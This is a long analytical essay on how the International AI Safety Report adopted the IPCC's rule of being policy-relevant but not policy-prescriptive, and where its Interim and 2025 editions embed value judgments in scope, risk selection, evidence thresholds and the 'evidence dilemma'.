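# "Policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive": the International AI Safety Report's rule against policy recommendations

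## Where the formula comes from: the climate panel and its critics

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the evidence on general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) and its risks. It is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and recommends no policies. That rule comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which describes its own work as "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive", meaning that it addresses questions policymakers have to decide but does not tell them which policy to choose.

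The IPCC assesses existing science for governments and does no new research. Its experts read the published work on a question and judge how far the findings hold. One working group covers the physical climate, another covers the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and a third covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. *Science for transformative change* (2024), an interview study of IPCC authors, reports that in the latest full round of assessment nearly 800 experts reviewed more than 66,000 articles and received 200,000 comments on their drafts.

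### A panel whose members are governments

The climate panel's members are states, although experts write its reports. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* points out that this was a new and risky design for a scientific assessment in 1988. It came out of a quarrel over who could be trusted to describe the problem.

In 1985 a group of scientists met at Villach in Austria, each in a personal capacity, and agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, then appointed a six-member advisory group together with an international council of scientific unions. One of the six, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said that it had "no money and no muscle". Scientists at workshops held under its name in 1987 nonetheless proposed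 limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, objects that the scientists had no standing to do this, because how much warming a society should tolerate is a value judgment.

Meanwhile, US government agencies had published conflicting assessments, and the Department of Energy rejected the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. The agencies compromised by asking for an "intergovernmental mechanism", and the two UN bodies set up the IPCC. Skodvin thinks the US government probably wanted more control over discussion of cutting emissions. Bolin, who became the panel's first chairman, liked the design because many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. The two motives are compatible, and both made governments more willing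 to accept the panel's work.

At first the IPCC debated responses to climate change as well as the science. Its third working group, called "Response Strategies" and chaired by an American, considered legal and institutional mechanisms for climate policy. Several developing countries disliked this. According to Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, they feared that the West, which dominated climate science, would use the panel to dictate the terms of global policy. In 1990 the UN created a separate negotiating committee to draft what became the 1992 climate convention, which Bolin was glad to see it do. In *Key issues during the first decade of IPCC Activities*, written some sixteen years after the panel's founding, he recalled that the third group had suffered from handling technical information and political judgments at the same time. The IPCC restructured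 the group in November 1992 and assigned it "technical assessments".

So the rule began as a settlement about where governments would bargain. Nobody had first shown that science could be free of values.

The wording came several years after the settlement and, according to the documents, was first used between 1997 and 1999. When the IPCC (1997) planned its third big report that September, it decided on a "policy-relevant synthesis" but did not use the word "prescriptive" in those decisions. Robert Watson, who became chairman that year, told treaty delegates in Bonn that the report would be "policy relevant not policy prescriptive". The quotation comes from the India Environment Portal's *Political science*, an undated article that lists a 1999 study of aviation as forthcoming. The full formula appears in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001), which attributes it to the 1997 decision and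 "other subsequent decisions".

Governments approved the panel's rules in October 1998 and have since amended them four times. The current text includes the line "IPCC reports should be neutral with respect to policy" (IPCC, 2013). By the mid-2010s the panel's website described its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* starts from that sentence and gives a history of the trouble it has caused.

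### Three claims in one sentence

A report is policy-relevant if it addresses questions that policymakers have to decide. It is non-prescriptive if it does not tell them which policy to choose. It is policy-neutral if it favours no policy over another, which is a stronger requirement because a report can favour a policy without recommending it.

The IPCC's scenarios show how a report can favour a policy without recommending it. In its 2014 report, many of the modelled futures that kept warming below the agreed danger threshold relied on "negative emissions", which meant growing plants on a vast scale, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. At the time these technologies barely existed. Pearce and Mahony complain that the IPCC and science advisers sidestepped whether societies would accept such a use of land, and underplayed how much the scenarios depended on it. The report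 never told governments to adopt the technology. Yet a minister who learns that the target is still within reach has less reason to order painful cuts now, and a technology that features in the world's most authoritative scenarios starts to look like a normal option. Mahony notes that it has since appeared in national planning. The report should have used a wider set of scenarios, but any set leaves some futures out, and the choice of which to leave out favours somebody's policy.

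The IPCC still deals with policy. Its rulebook gives it the task of assessing "options for adaptation and mitigation", and the *Summary for Policymakers* from its restructured third group has a section on the economics of policy instruments. The IPCC's communication guidance likewise says that the panel does not advocate particular actions, "though it may lay out policy options". Assessing options means stating what each available policy would probably achieve and cost, without stating which to choose. This lends itself to conditional statements, such as which routes are open to governments if they want to stay below 2°C, and what each route requires. Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of the third working group, has compared the authors' job to map-making.

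Staying relevant to policy without prescribing it is harder than it sounds, partly for reasons unconnected with the rule. One author interviewed for *Science for transformative change* explained that the research on carbon taxes is contradictory, because they work in one place and fail in another. All 18 experts in that study thought the IPCC had largely managed to stay relevant without prescribing, though about 60 were invited, so satisfied experts may be over-represented. Some start from goals that governments have already adopted, such as those of the Paris Agreement. Others frame the issue in terms that politicians already use, or avoid the subject of responsibility, which includes not mentioning who emits the gases. Leaving out responsibility does keep a text from prescribing, but it is hard to call neutral, because the countries that emit most have the most to gain from the omission.

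### Line by line

Governments have the most control over the summaries. Experts and governments review the draft of a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates then approve it line by line in plenary. The underlying chapters are also reviewed, but the working group accepts them without line-by-line approval, and the lead authors are responsible for their final wording. The delegates aim for consensus. If they don't reach it, the rules require the panel to explain the differing views and, on request, to record them.

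Bolin described what this was like in 1995. The second report ran to some 2,500 pages, and each working group had to condense its share to about ten. He wrote that the dispute was over which conclusions to include in the summary and how to word them, not whether the chapters were right. An author of a later summary on mitigation complained that the search for consensus had made the text vaguer, until "in some places not much substance remained".

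The philosophers Brown and Havstad quote that complaint in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy* and build a case on it. They argue that the IPCC's reports cannot be policy-neutral, because governments nominate the authors, comment on the drafts and negotiate the summaries. Even the IPCC's statement that it is neutral was negotiated, and a source close to the talks told them the statement was meant to limit the panel's influence on climate treaties. Brown and Havstad consider the politics unavoidable and in some ways healthy, but they object to calling the reports neutral. Readers respect the reports as independent science, and because they believe the process is free of politics, they cannot hold anyone to account for the political choices in it. Critics then call the panel's work "junk science", and hardly anyone asks whether it serves the public interest.

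They overstate how much of an IPCC report is negotiated line by line. They write that this negotiation generally produces the text of every part, but both the 1997 rules and Bolin's account contradict that for the chapters. Their argument still holds, because the summaries are the part that busy ministers read.

Brown and Havstad want openness about values in place of neutrality. Climate scientists would ask the public which values should guide their judgments, and state in their publications where those values had made a difference, much as researchers now declare conflicts of interest. Policymakers would treat each policy as a hypothesis, watch its effects and adjust it. *Public participation, ethical expertise and epistemic authority*, a commentary from the University of Birmingham, warns that giving up neutrality would put the panel's authority at risk. But it is responding to a bolder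 proposal, in which the IPCC would advocate particular policies. A panel could declare its values and still recommend no policies, so Brown and Havstad's criticism applies to the word "neutral" but not to "not policy-prescriptive".

### The burning embers

The longest-running dispute over where relevance ends and prescription begins concerns a diagram known as the "burning embers". In the 1992 convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define danger. To help them, a team of IPCC authors drew the diagram for the 2001 report. Each bar represents a different kind of harm and shades from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises. The team blurred the colours on purpose because they were using expert judgment to extend uncertain regional findings to the whole globe. According to Mahony's reconstruction from interviews, they planned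 to judge only the evidence and let policymakers decide how much red was too much.

Government reviewers did not accept that division of labour. A United States reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence to judge what counts as dangerous came too close to prescription. Other reviewers found the diagram too conservative about when the dangers would begin. Reviewers disagreed again over the next report. An American reviewer called the chapter too normative, verging on the "theological", while a German one wanted it to engage much more closely with 2°C as a possible limit. For the fifth report, the authors drafted a version of the diagram that related the embers to the 1.5°C and 2°C targets. At the approval session, the United Kingdom, with Slovenia's support, proposed deleting the dotted lines so that the figure would appear scientifically neutral.

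No version of the diagram contained a recommendation. The reviewers were fighting over the step from estimating the damage at each level of warming to deciding where the colour changes, which any colour scale requires. Mahony concludes that countries disagree about where the boundary between science and policy lies, and that authors and governments have to negotiate it each time. That seems right about the diagram, but it is less clear that it holds for the whole formula. The American and German governments disagreed about whether the diagram was neutral, but either could have checked whether the chapter told governments to adopt a limit.

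### How much evidence is enough

A more general argument applies even to authors who draw no diagrams and answer to no government. Any scientist who accepts or rejects a claim may be wrong, which philosophers call inductive risk. They argue that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each error would be.

Suppose the evidence gives a 10% chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre this century, and a coastal city has to decide whether to treat that risk as established and build a wall. If it builds and the water stays low, it wastes $1 billion. If it doesn't build and the water rises that far, it loses $19 billion more than it would have with a wall. Not building has an expected cost of $1.9 billion (10% of $19 billion) and building has an expected cost of $0.9 billion (90% of $1 billion), so the city should build.

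A farming district further along the coast has the same evidence and would waste the same $1 billion on a needless wall, but a flood would cost it only $3 billion. Ignoring the risk costs the district $0.3 billion on average and acting on it costs $0.9 billion, so it should wait. In general, it pays to act when the probability exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed warning. That threshold is 5% for the city and 25% for the district, so a 10% probability is high enough for the city to act but not the district, and neither has made a mistake about the science.

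An assessment author has to write one sentence for both the city and the district. Listing the metre of sea-level rise among the established risks suits the city, while leaving it out suits the district. The IPCC faced a similar choice in its 2007 report. New model results pointed to a much faster rise in sea level than earlier assessments had, but the method was new and the authors could not reach consensus on the results, so they kept them out of the headline figures. Pearce and Mahony wonder whether that served the people who have to plan coastal cities. The scientific caution behind a high bar for evidence guards against false alarms but makes missed warnings more likely.

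The standard reply is that the author can report the 10% and let the city and the district each apply its own threshold. This is a good reply, and the IPCC has done much to follow it by using fixed terms for how likely an outcome is and how confident the authors are. Interviewees in *Science for transformative change* praised this system, and one called it a "brilliant innovation".

But someone also has to decide whether to accept the 10% figure. Suppose a second, equally credible model gives 4%. The city's threshold is 5%, so whether it builds the wall now depends on which model the authors trust, or on how they combine the two, and they have to decide that before they give the city a number. Confidence levels can also be negotiated. One IPCC author described lowering them when a colleague was unhappy with a statement. In 2007, IPCC authors could not agree to include the new results in the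 headline figures, even with a caveat. Frisch (2020) adds an ethical objection in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, arguing that scientists who retreat into hedged statements can end up avoiding their responsibility to give the public their judgment.

Reporting probabilities therefore reduces the role of values but does not eliminate it. According to Elabbar, whose case study is the IPCC's assessment of climate impacts, philosophers who work on the question generally agree that an advisory body has to justify its standards of evidence partly by values other than the pursuit of truth. They disagree about whether it should apply one high standard throughout or let the standard vary.

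## The rule is adopted for AI, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, the British government proposed an AI panel modelled on the climate panel, then changed the proposal within a week. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak said the world had no shared understanding of the risks of AI and wanted to "take inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". A global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations attending his forthcoming summit, would publish a report on the state of AI science.

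The experts' role shrank at the summit, which was held at Bletchley Park in England. Britain chaired the meeting and on 2 November issued a statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The statement put Bengio in charge of the report and made the nominated experts his advisers. The European Union and twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support the work. The report would summarise existing research and help to inform policymaking, but it would "not make policy or regulatory recommendations".

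Three months later the rule became stricter. Principle 11 of the project's principles and procedures, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), reads: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." It is the only principle that uses "will" instead of "should" (reports "should be transparent about the sources used", for example). It also added neutrality, which is a bigger commitment than making no recommendations and, as the IPCC's scenarios had shown, much harder to keep.

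Neither document uses the IPCC's own wording, and Bengio's team chose different words again when they explained the rule in the Interim Report of May 2024. Even so, Bengio called the project "inspired by" the climate panel in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 report, described it as "kind of trying to be like the IPCC report" for AI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). A journalist, Hemmadi (2024), came closest to the IPCC's wording in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, writing that the Interim Report was "meant to inform, not direct, policymakers".

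The wording has continued to change. The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that the Report "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach". This improves on principle 11 because a reader can search the text for endorsements but cannot check it for neutrality in the same way.

### Reasons given and reasons inferred

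Britain gave no reason for the rule in either founding document. Bengio wrote that the Interim Report made no policy recommendations "as requested", so the rule seems to have come from the governments that wanted the report rather than the scientists who wrote it.

The scientists have since explained why they agree with the rule. In the introduction to the Interim Report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), they left it to policymakers to balance the opportunities of AI against its risks, and to judge how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Bengio gave much the same reason at a summit in India in February 2026. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he said that policymaking always involves a tension between values, objectives and interests, and that "we shouldn't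 make those choices". Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report and a former White House science official, argued at the same summit that states will want many different policies, and that it isn't the Report's mandate to direct how people should think about the evidence.

Scientific credibility is harder to establish as a motive. At the same session Bengio said that scientists should put in writing only what they are totally sure of, especially when policymakers will act on it. A recommendation can't meet that standard, since it depends on values as well as facts, but he was talking about rigour in general and did not make that connection himself. The clearest statement of the motive concerns the UN Panel, a group of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. In July 2026 Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, reported that the panel's first publication left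 out recommendations to stay strictly evidence-based and to keep governments from politicising its work. Bengio probably held the same view in 2023, though this is an inference from what he endorsed later.

A further reason, which seems obvious but is only an inference, is that governments as far apart as those of the United States and China might not have backed a report that would tell them what to do. Many had not yet decided what they wanted. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute* that during the summit Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, would not rule out a licensing regime for advanced AI but wanted to see whether Canada's allies adopted one. A report that recommended licences would have endorsed a policy he was still undecided about.

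The climate panel's governments had a similar worry, but they approve the panel's summaries, so each always has a reason to keep out advice it would appear to endorse. The Bletchley governments never had to approve a text, so the rule could have persuaded them only at the start, when they were deciding whether to lend their names and nominate experts.

### The Chair has the last word

Under the UK government's procedures, Bengio makes the final decisions on the Report's scope, writers, and content, including its wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, which has a nominee from each participating government and one from the United Nations, comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to get its members to agree, and he decides if they can't. Members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

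This made the work fast. Bengio's team published the Interim Report on 17 May 2024, six and a half months after the Bletchley summit. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School, says an IPCC report typically takes five to seven years. On that timetable, the first report on AI would have appeared between late 2028 and late 2030. The IPCC takes longer partly because it reads far more literature, but a text that 195 governments must approve line by line can't appear in half a year.

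The rule also protected the writers from pressure. Countries with large resource sectors had reportedly lobbied to weaken the IPCC's conclusions. The day after his appointment, Bengio told Hemmadi that he feared similar lobbying but thought the tight deadline would limit it. Pouget and colleagues add that bargaining does the most damage where the science is most uncertain, for instance when authors attach probabilities to future scenarios. Much of the Interim Report is about such scenarios.

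The writers were less independent of Britain than of the other governments. The British government commissioned Bengio, set the procedures alone and housed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute. Bengio stressed in his foreword that Britain had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", but the other governments had to take this largely on trust.

The arrangement may leave the report with less political backing, because Bengio signs it off and no ministry official has to read or defend it. Governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the result later. Pouget and colleagues credit this process with helping the IPCC's findings enter national and international policy. They also consider involvement in the drafting valuable in itself, because the officials who negotiate go on to take part in other talks.

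They proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad one in which governments took part, and independent scientists would write a yearly one on the risks of advanced AI, with little input from policymakers. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's two dozen authors, had helped to write the Interim Report, but they were frank about its weaknesses, including the small number of mostly rich countries involved.

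They also describe the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which works rather like Bengio's body. It takes data and comments from governments but does not ask them to approve its reports, which the General Assembly then acknowledges in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubt that a UN panel on AI could copy it, because radiation science is fairly stable, unlike AI science, and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, which an AI panel could not.

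A report can still have influence without formal approval. The same paper cites the Stern Review of 2006, an analysis of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and the UN later used in its own work. Governments did not negotiate its text either. But Nicholas Stern argued openly for strong and early action, so his success is poor evidence that a report can have influence with neither government approval nor recommendations.

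### Stricter than the climate panel

In the Interim Report, Bengio's team followed a stricter rule than the IPCC, which assesses policy options without choosing among them. They wrote in the executive summary that the report "does not discuss policy interventions for mitigating risks", and they covered only technical methods, such as training models to resist misuse and monitoring them after release. They also did not address how regulation might affect the speed of AI development, although they named regulation as one of the two things that speed depends on.

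Principle 11 did not require this, since an author can describe what a licensing law would probably achieve and cost while staying neutral on whether to pass one. Bengio's team did not explain why it went further than the rule. The short deadline may be the reason, as Bengio mentioned in a closing note that it had forced difficult decisions about scope.

The omission left a gap in the account of the risks. According to the executive summary, experts often disagree about large-scale dangers because they have different expectations about which steps society will take to limit them and how well those steps will work. Suppose two experts hold identical views about the technology. One expects governments to impose effective safety tests and puts the chance of some disaster at 1%, while the other expects no such tests and puts it at 10%. Their estimates differ only because they expect governments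 to act differently, and evidence on whether safety tests work would help to settle the disagreement. A minister who learns only that expert estimates range from 1% to 10% will conclude instead that the science is unsettled.

The report does not follow its rule everywhere, and is better for it. Its privacy section notes that some recent regulations require developers to collect as little personal data as possible, and questions how far anyone can do this with general-purpose AI. This is a sceptical assessment of a policy, but it doesn't tell any government to repeal or keep these regulations. Bengio has since come to want more assessment of this kind. At the 2026 session in India he called the ban on recommendations "a great mandate" but said that a step was missing between the science and the political decision, in which scientists would set out reasonable options and their expected consequences.

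Two years earlier, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, had asked for something similar. He used his right to record a differing view to ask that future editions cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce harm to society, alongside the technical ones. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, carried out before developers build and release a system, and called their absence a significant omission. The first request fits within principle 11. The second is closer to a policy recommendation, because he wanted the report to include the "importance" of these assessments, and stressing the importance of a safeguard more or less amounts to recommending it.

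### An appeal to precaution

The Interim Report is also less neutral than its introduction suggests. The introduction leaves policymakers to judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution", but the conclusion invokes the precautionary principle, which it says "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to devote resources to studying the risks and "addressing" them.

The precautionary principle is that governments should act against a potentially grave harm before they have full proof of it. Adopting it means choosing a level of caution. In the sea-wall example, it favors the city's decision to build over the farming district's decision to wait. The Interim Report, in its introduction, assigns that kind of decision to policymakers.

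In their defence, the writers named no law or regulator, and a call for more research and agreement is about the mildest advice scientists can give, though "addressing" the risks goes beyond studying them. The sentence could also be read as saying that governments should see an urgent need if they accept the precautionary principle, but the writers didn't state that condition. A government that cared more about catching up in AI than about guarding against uncertain dangers would have good reason to feel that the report had taken a side. Adding "for governments that accept it" after "the precautionary principle" would have solved the problem.

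Seoighe's other recorded objection was to the tone, which he found "excessively negative". He conceded that the report describes the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could suggest that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers might then take less notice of it. The text partly supports his objection. Bengio's team repeatedly insisted that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and they listed benefits in medicine, education and research. But they limited the report to risks and did not try to assess the benefits in full, even though they asked policymakers to weigh the two against each other.

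He recorded the only two dissents in the appendix. The other 31 members of the Expert Advisory Panel recorded none, but that is weak evidence that none of them shared either of his objections, because recording a view was optional and an objection that Bengio had already addressed would not appear. Pouget and colleagues took the complaint about tone seriously, as a sign that many countries care at least as much about the benefits of AI as about its dangers.

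### A chair with opinions

Bengio had strong views on policy before he took the job, and he kept voicing them afterward. By November 2023 he had signed open letters calling for a pause in the development of more powerful models, for governments to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, and for more spending on safety. In his interview with Hemmadi the day after his appointment, he argued that companies should have to prove to independent scientists that their advanced models are safe. Companies that did so would get a licence, which they would lose if they later misbehaved. The same article states that his report will make no recommendations.

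Bengio held the two roles at about the same time. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first circulated in the month before the Bletchley summit, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, three days after the Interim Report came out. At least three of Bengio's co-authors, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, were also senior advisers to the Interim Report.

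A disclaimer near the front of the Interim Report states that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", the individual contributors or the governments. Two sentences later, it gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for the text. The two statements are compatible, since a person can take responsibility for a fair summary of views he doesn't share. But readers have to trust that the Chair kept his opinions out of the report, even though he could change any word of it.

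The text suggests that Bengio mostly kept his own policy views out of the report. A chair set on making the case for licences would probably not have let through the findings that there was "no strong evidence" that the AI systems of the time could help anyone make biological weapons, and that they lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such warnings. Bengio relies on this kind of mixture because, as he said in India, everyone is biased, himself included, and rigour needs a group of people who can catch one another overstepping. But he appointed the writers and advisers and can overrule them, a weakness that the IPCC's group doesn't have.

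Outside the Report, Bengio usually says which role he is speaking in. At the launch of the 2026 edition he backed an international agreement on AI, speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with him. He was less careful in his post on the Interim Report. One of the "main takeaways" he listed was that societies should use their power over the course of AI "as soon as possible", whereas the executive summary says only that the outcome depends on what societies and governments choose.

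## The January 2025 report and the charge of hidden value judgments

Bengio's team published the first full report in January 2025. Its introduction came closer than before to the climate panel's formula, describing the report as "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive". The 96 contributing experts, who included nominees of 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, wrote that the report "does not recommend specific policies". The word "specific" leaves some room for more general recommendations, which Bengio and colleagues used.

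The January 2025 report ends many sections with "key challenges" for policymakers. One set concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the report, a law requiring watermarks (hidden signatures that mark text as AI-generated) would be unenforceable for open language models because nobody knows how to make a watermark that users can't remove. This rules out one policy without recommending another. The writers add that there is "no single correct answer" on regulating these models, since governments have different priorities. These passages contain a small amount of the policy assessment that the Interim Report had mostly avoided. The writers again declined to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development.

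The January 2025 report also lists six questions and reports broad agreement among researchers that progress on them would help. Some are purely scientific, such as how AI models work internally, but others take a policy for granted. "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?" assumes that somebody should set thresholds. The question of how policymakers can best get information that matters for public safety assumes that they should have it. Most readers will accept both assumptions, but a government that wanted to leave safety to the companies could fairly object to them.

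The January 2025 report gave advice in two places. It said that "policymakers should seek more evidence from real-world applications" of risk management, and it concluded that there was an "urgent need to work towards international agreement". The Interim Report had derived a similar need from the precautionary principle. The January conclusion omitted the principle and based the urgency on the likely impact of AI and the chance of rapid progress. These are factual claims, and they make agreement urgent only for a reader who also thinks that acting late is worse than acting needlessly. The advice is mild, but the description "not in any way prescriptive" is too strong, and the value premise is harder to spot than it was in 2024.

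### Scope, risks, evidence and remedies

Even where the report gives no advice, it can reflect value judgments in what it covers, which risks it lists, how much evidence it requires and which remedies it examines.

The January report is most open about its scope. It says the benefits of general-purpose AI, "although they are vast", are "beyond this report's scope". That choice reflects a judgment that governments need a shared account of the harms more than one of the benefits. The report states this limit several times and adds that sound policymaking has to consider both. It also explains why it leaves out narrow AI, which does a single task, and autonomous weapons, which other forums cover. The omission of benefits still matters. A health minister deciding whether clinics may use a chatbot will learn that chatbots give false medical answers, but not how many patients would otherwise get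 no answer. Because the report discloses the omission, the minister knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere.

The report is much less open about how its writers chose the risks. It sorts thirteen risks into "malicious use risks; risks from malfunctions; and systemic risks" without explaining why it chose these thirteen or these groups. Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, asked "How did they decide what went in?" in his seminar slides, *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*. The closest thing to an answer he could quote was a passage about the experts' continuing disagreements.

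How the report groups risks also matters. It puts racial and political bias under malfunctions, next to unreliability, which suggests that engineers should repair it. Under systemic risks, next to the market power of a few companies, bias would have looked more like a matter for discrimination law. Knott thinks "malfunction" is mostly right. The choice is defensible, but it implies a view about who should fix the problem, and the writers don't mention that they made a choice. This is odd, because the report's own table of risk-management practices includes methods for choosing risks, such as the Delphi method, in which a panel works towards consensus through a series of questionnaires. The writers don't report whether they used this or a similar method.

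The January 2025 report discloses only part of what a reader needs to know about how it judges evidence. It notes that some of its sources have not been peer reviewed, and it lists signs of a good source, such as clear methods and fair treatment of objections. Another sign is that a work "has been influential in the scientific community", which favours subjects that many researchers already study. The report does not state how much evidence makes a harm "well established", or when a lack of evidence should be reassuring. Setting those thresholds involves inductive risk.

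Two of the report's findings show the difference this makes. On the manipulation of public opinion, the report cites a review of 99 studies of fake news. Only eight had tried to measure its direct effects, and those generally found that few people consumed it. The report cautions that the thin evidence reflects "research gaps rather than a proven ineffectiveness of such campaigns". On privacy, the executive summary states without such a caution that "researchers have not found evidence of widespread privacy violations", although a later section says that much about leaks of personal data is unknown. Either treatment may be right, but someone who reads the summary on privacy and the chapter on propaganda will worry more about propaganda, partly because only that finding comes with a warning against complacency.

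The third part of the report, "Technical approaches to risk management", reflects a judgment that a scientific report should examine remedies that engineers can build and test. The report discloses this focus but gives no reason for it. The rule against policy recommendations may be the reason, since writing about filters feels less prescriptive than writing about licences. Yet a minister who has read a lot about filters and little about licences is better prepared to choose filters. The report does cover more than the section's title suggests. Its table includes audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and it describes many of the techniques as ones that "companies can employ and regulators can require".

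### The evidence dilemma

The best-known idea in the January report is the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance so suddenly that policymakers have to weigh benefits and risks before much evidence exists. If they act early, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait, they could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". The report's example of a sudden risk is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

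The report presents the two risks unevenly. In its account, acting too early wastes some effort, while waiting too long may do irreparable damage. It omits most of the harm an unnecessary rule can do. Such a rule can delay useful products, give an advantage to large companies that can afford the lawyers, and stay in force long after people have forgotten its purpose.

Suppose some danger would do $20 billion of damage, and a safety rule that costs companies $1 billion would prevent it. The rule is worth having if the danger is more than 5% likely. If the rule also delays medical uses of AI worth $5 billion, it costs $6 billion, and the danger has to be more than 30% likely. A policymaker who thinks of a false alarm as merely "unnecessary" will use something like the 5% threshold.

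Leaving out benefits therefore affects how the report describes the dilemma, as well as which topics it covers. The greatest harm from an unnecessary rule is often the loss of benefits, so a report that doesn't assess them can't properly describe the downside of acting early. In the sentence before the dilemma, the report does mention that policymakers will have to weigh benefits, but it doesn't include lost benefits in the downside of acting early.

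In the report's defence, the harms may really be that unequal. A parliament can repeal a law, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The report should have made this argument for caution openly instead of building it into the wording of a dilemma. Its example of cheating doesn't support this argument, because it shows how fast a risk can arise, not that the risk is irreversible.

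The report then mentions arrangements that "may reduce this dilemma". Some introduce safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, which resembles the licensing that Bengio had argued for in 2023. The report describes these as arrangements that companies and governments are already developing, which is accurate and doesn't endorse any of them. The passage would have been more balanced if it had also mentioned letting courts award damages after harm occurs, which the report discusses separately, mostly as a difficulty.

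A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the dilemma more evenly. They wrote that acting too early can mean "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting can expose society to "potentially serious negative impacts". This wording adds a lasting downside to acting early and drops the word "impossible" from the description of waiting, but it still doesn't mention lost benefits.

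### Safety as a property of whole systems

The most detailed attack on the technical focus came about a week after publication. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argued that the writers had misunderstood what safety is. Dobbe, who studies AI in public services, energy and healthcare at Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazardous software for decades. Its central idea is that nobody can tell whether a component is safe by examining it alone, because safety depends on how the software, its operators, their instructions and their surroundings work together.

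Making a model more reliable therefore does not show that anyone is safer. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition that works perfectly for people who use it to persecute a minority. Flying, by contrast, stays safe even though the AI models that forecast weather for airlines are sometimes wrong, because crews get live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

He finds the opposite view in the January report's glossary, which defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The glossary defines a system as models combined with parts such as interfaces and content filters, leaving out the people who use it. He overlooks a broader definition in the introduction, but that one also leaves out users.

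How the system is defined affects which policies come to mind. Suppose a clerk in a benefits office relies on a chatbot to decide claims. If the system ends at the content filter, the obvious remedy is a better filter. A government that counts the clerk as part of the system can also consider training, a rule that a second person must check each refusal, or a ban on using chatbots for such decisions. Dobbe concludes that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be to avoid general-purpose AI and build something simpler. A survey of techniques for making general-purpose AI safer is unlikely to lead a reader to that option.

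He also objects to the report's description of malfunctions as harm that can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Once developers know about a fault, they can foresee the harm, whatever the user intended. He thinks the wording could shift responsibility from the companies to people who could not have spotted the problem. The report discusses legal liability in another chapter, but he is right that its summary of malfunctions puts the user's intentions first.

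Dobbe complains that the report lists risks "without broader reflection on how complete these lists are" and without describing how its writers chose them. Both complaints are correct. He promises to consider what might be missing, but then turns to definitions and never names an omitted risk. So he shows that the selection is unexplained, which is a less serious fault than a bad selection.

He is less fair when he suggests that the writers mostly ignored the wider view of safety. They call a system safety approach "helpful", as he acknowledges. In the same chapter they call risk and safety "contentious concepts", because the words leave open whose safety is at stake, and insist that managing the risks "cannot be left in the hands of the scientific community alone". That is close to his own position, but little of it reached the front of the report, where ministers are most likely to see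 it.

Dobbe writes that system safety is missing from the report's "executive summary and recommendations", but the report has no recommendations. The phrase may be a slip or a loose name for the key findings. Still, Dobbe had read the text closely enough to cite it by page and thought of part of it as advice, so a hurried official could easily do the same.

### When the demand for evidence favours inaction

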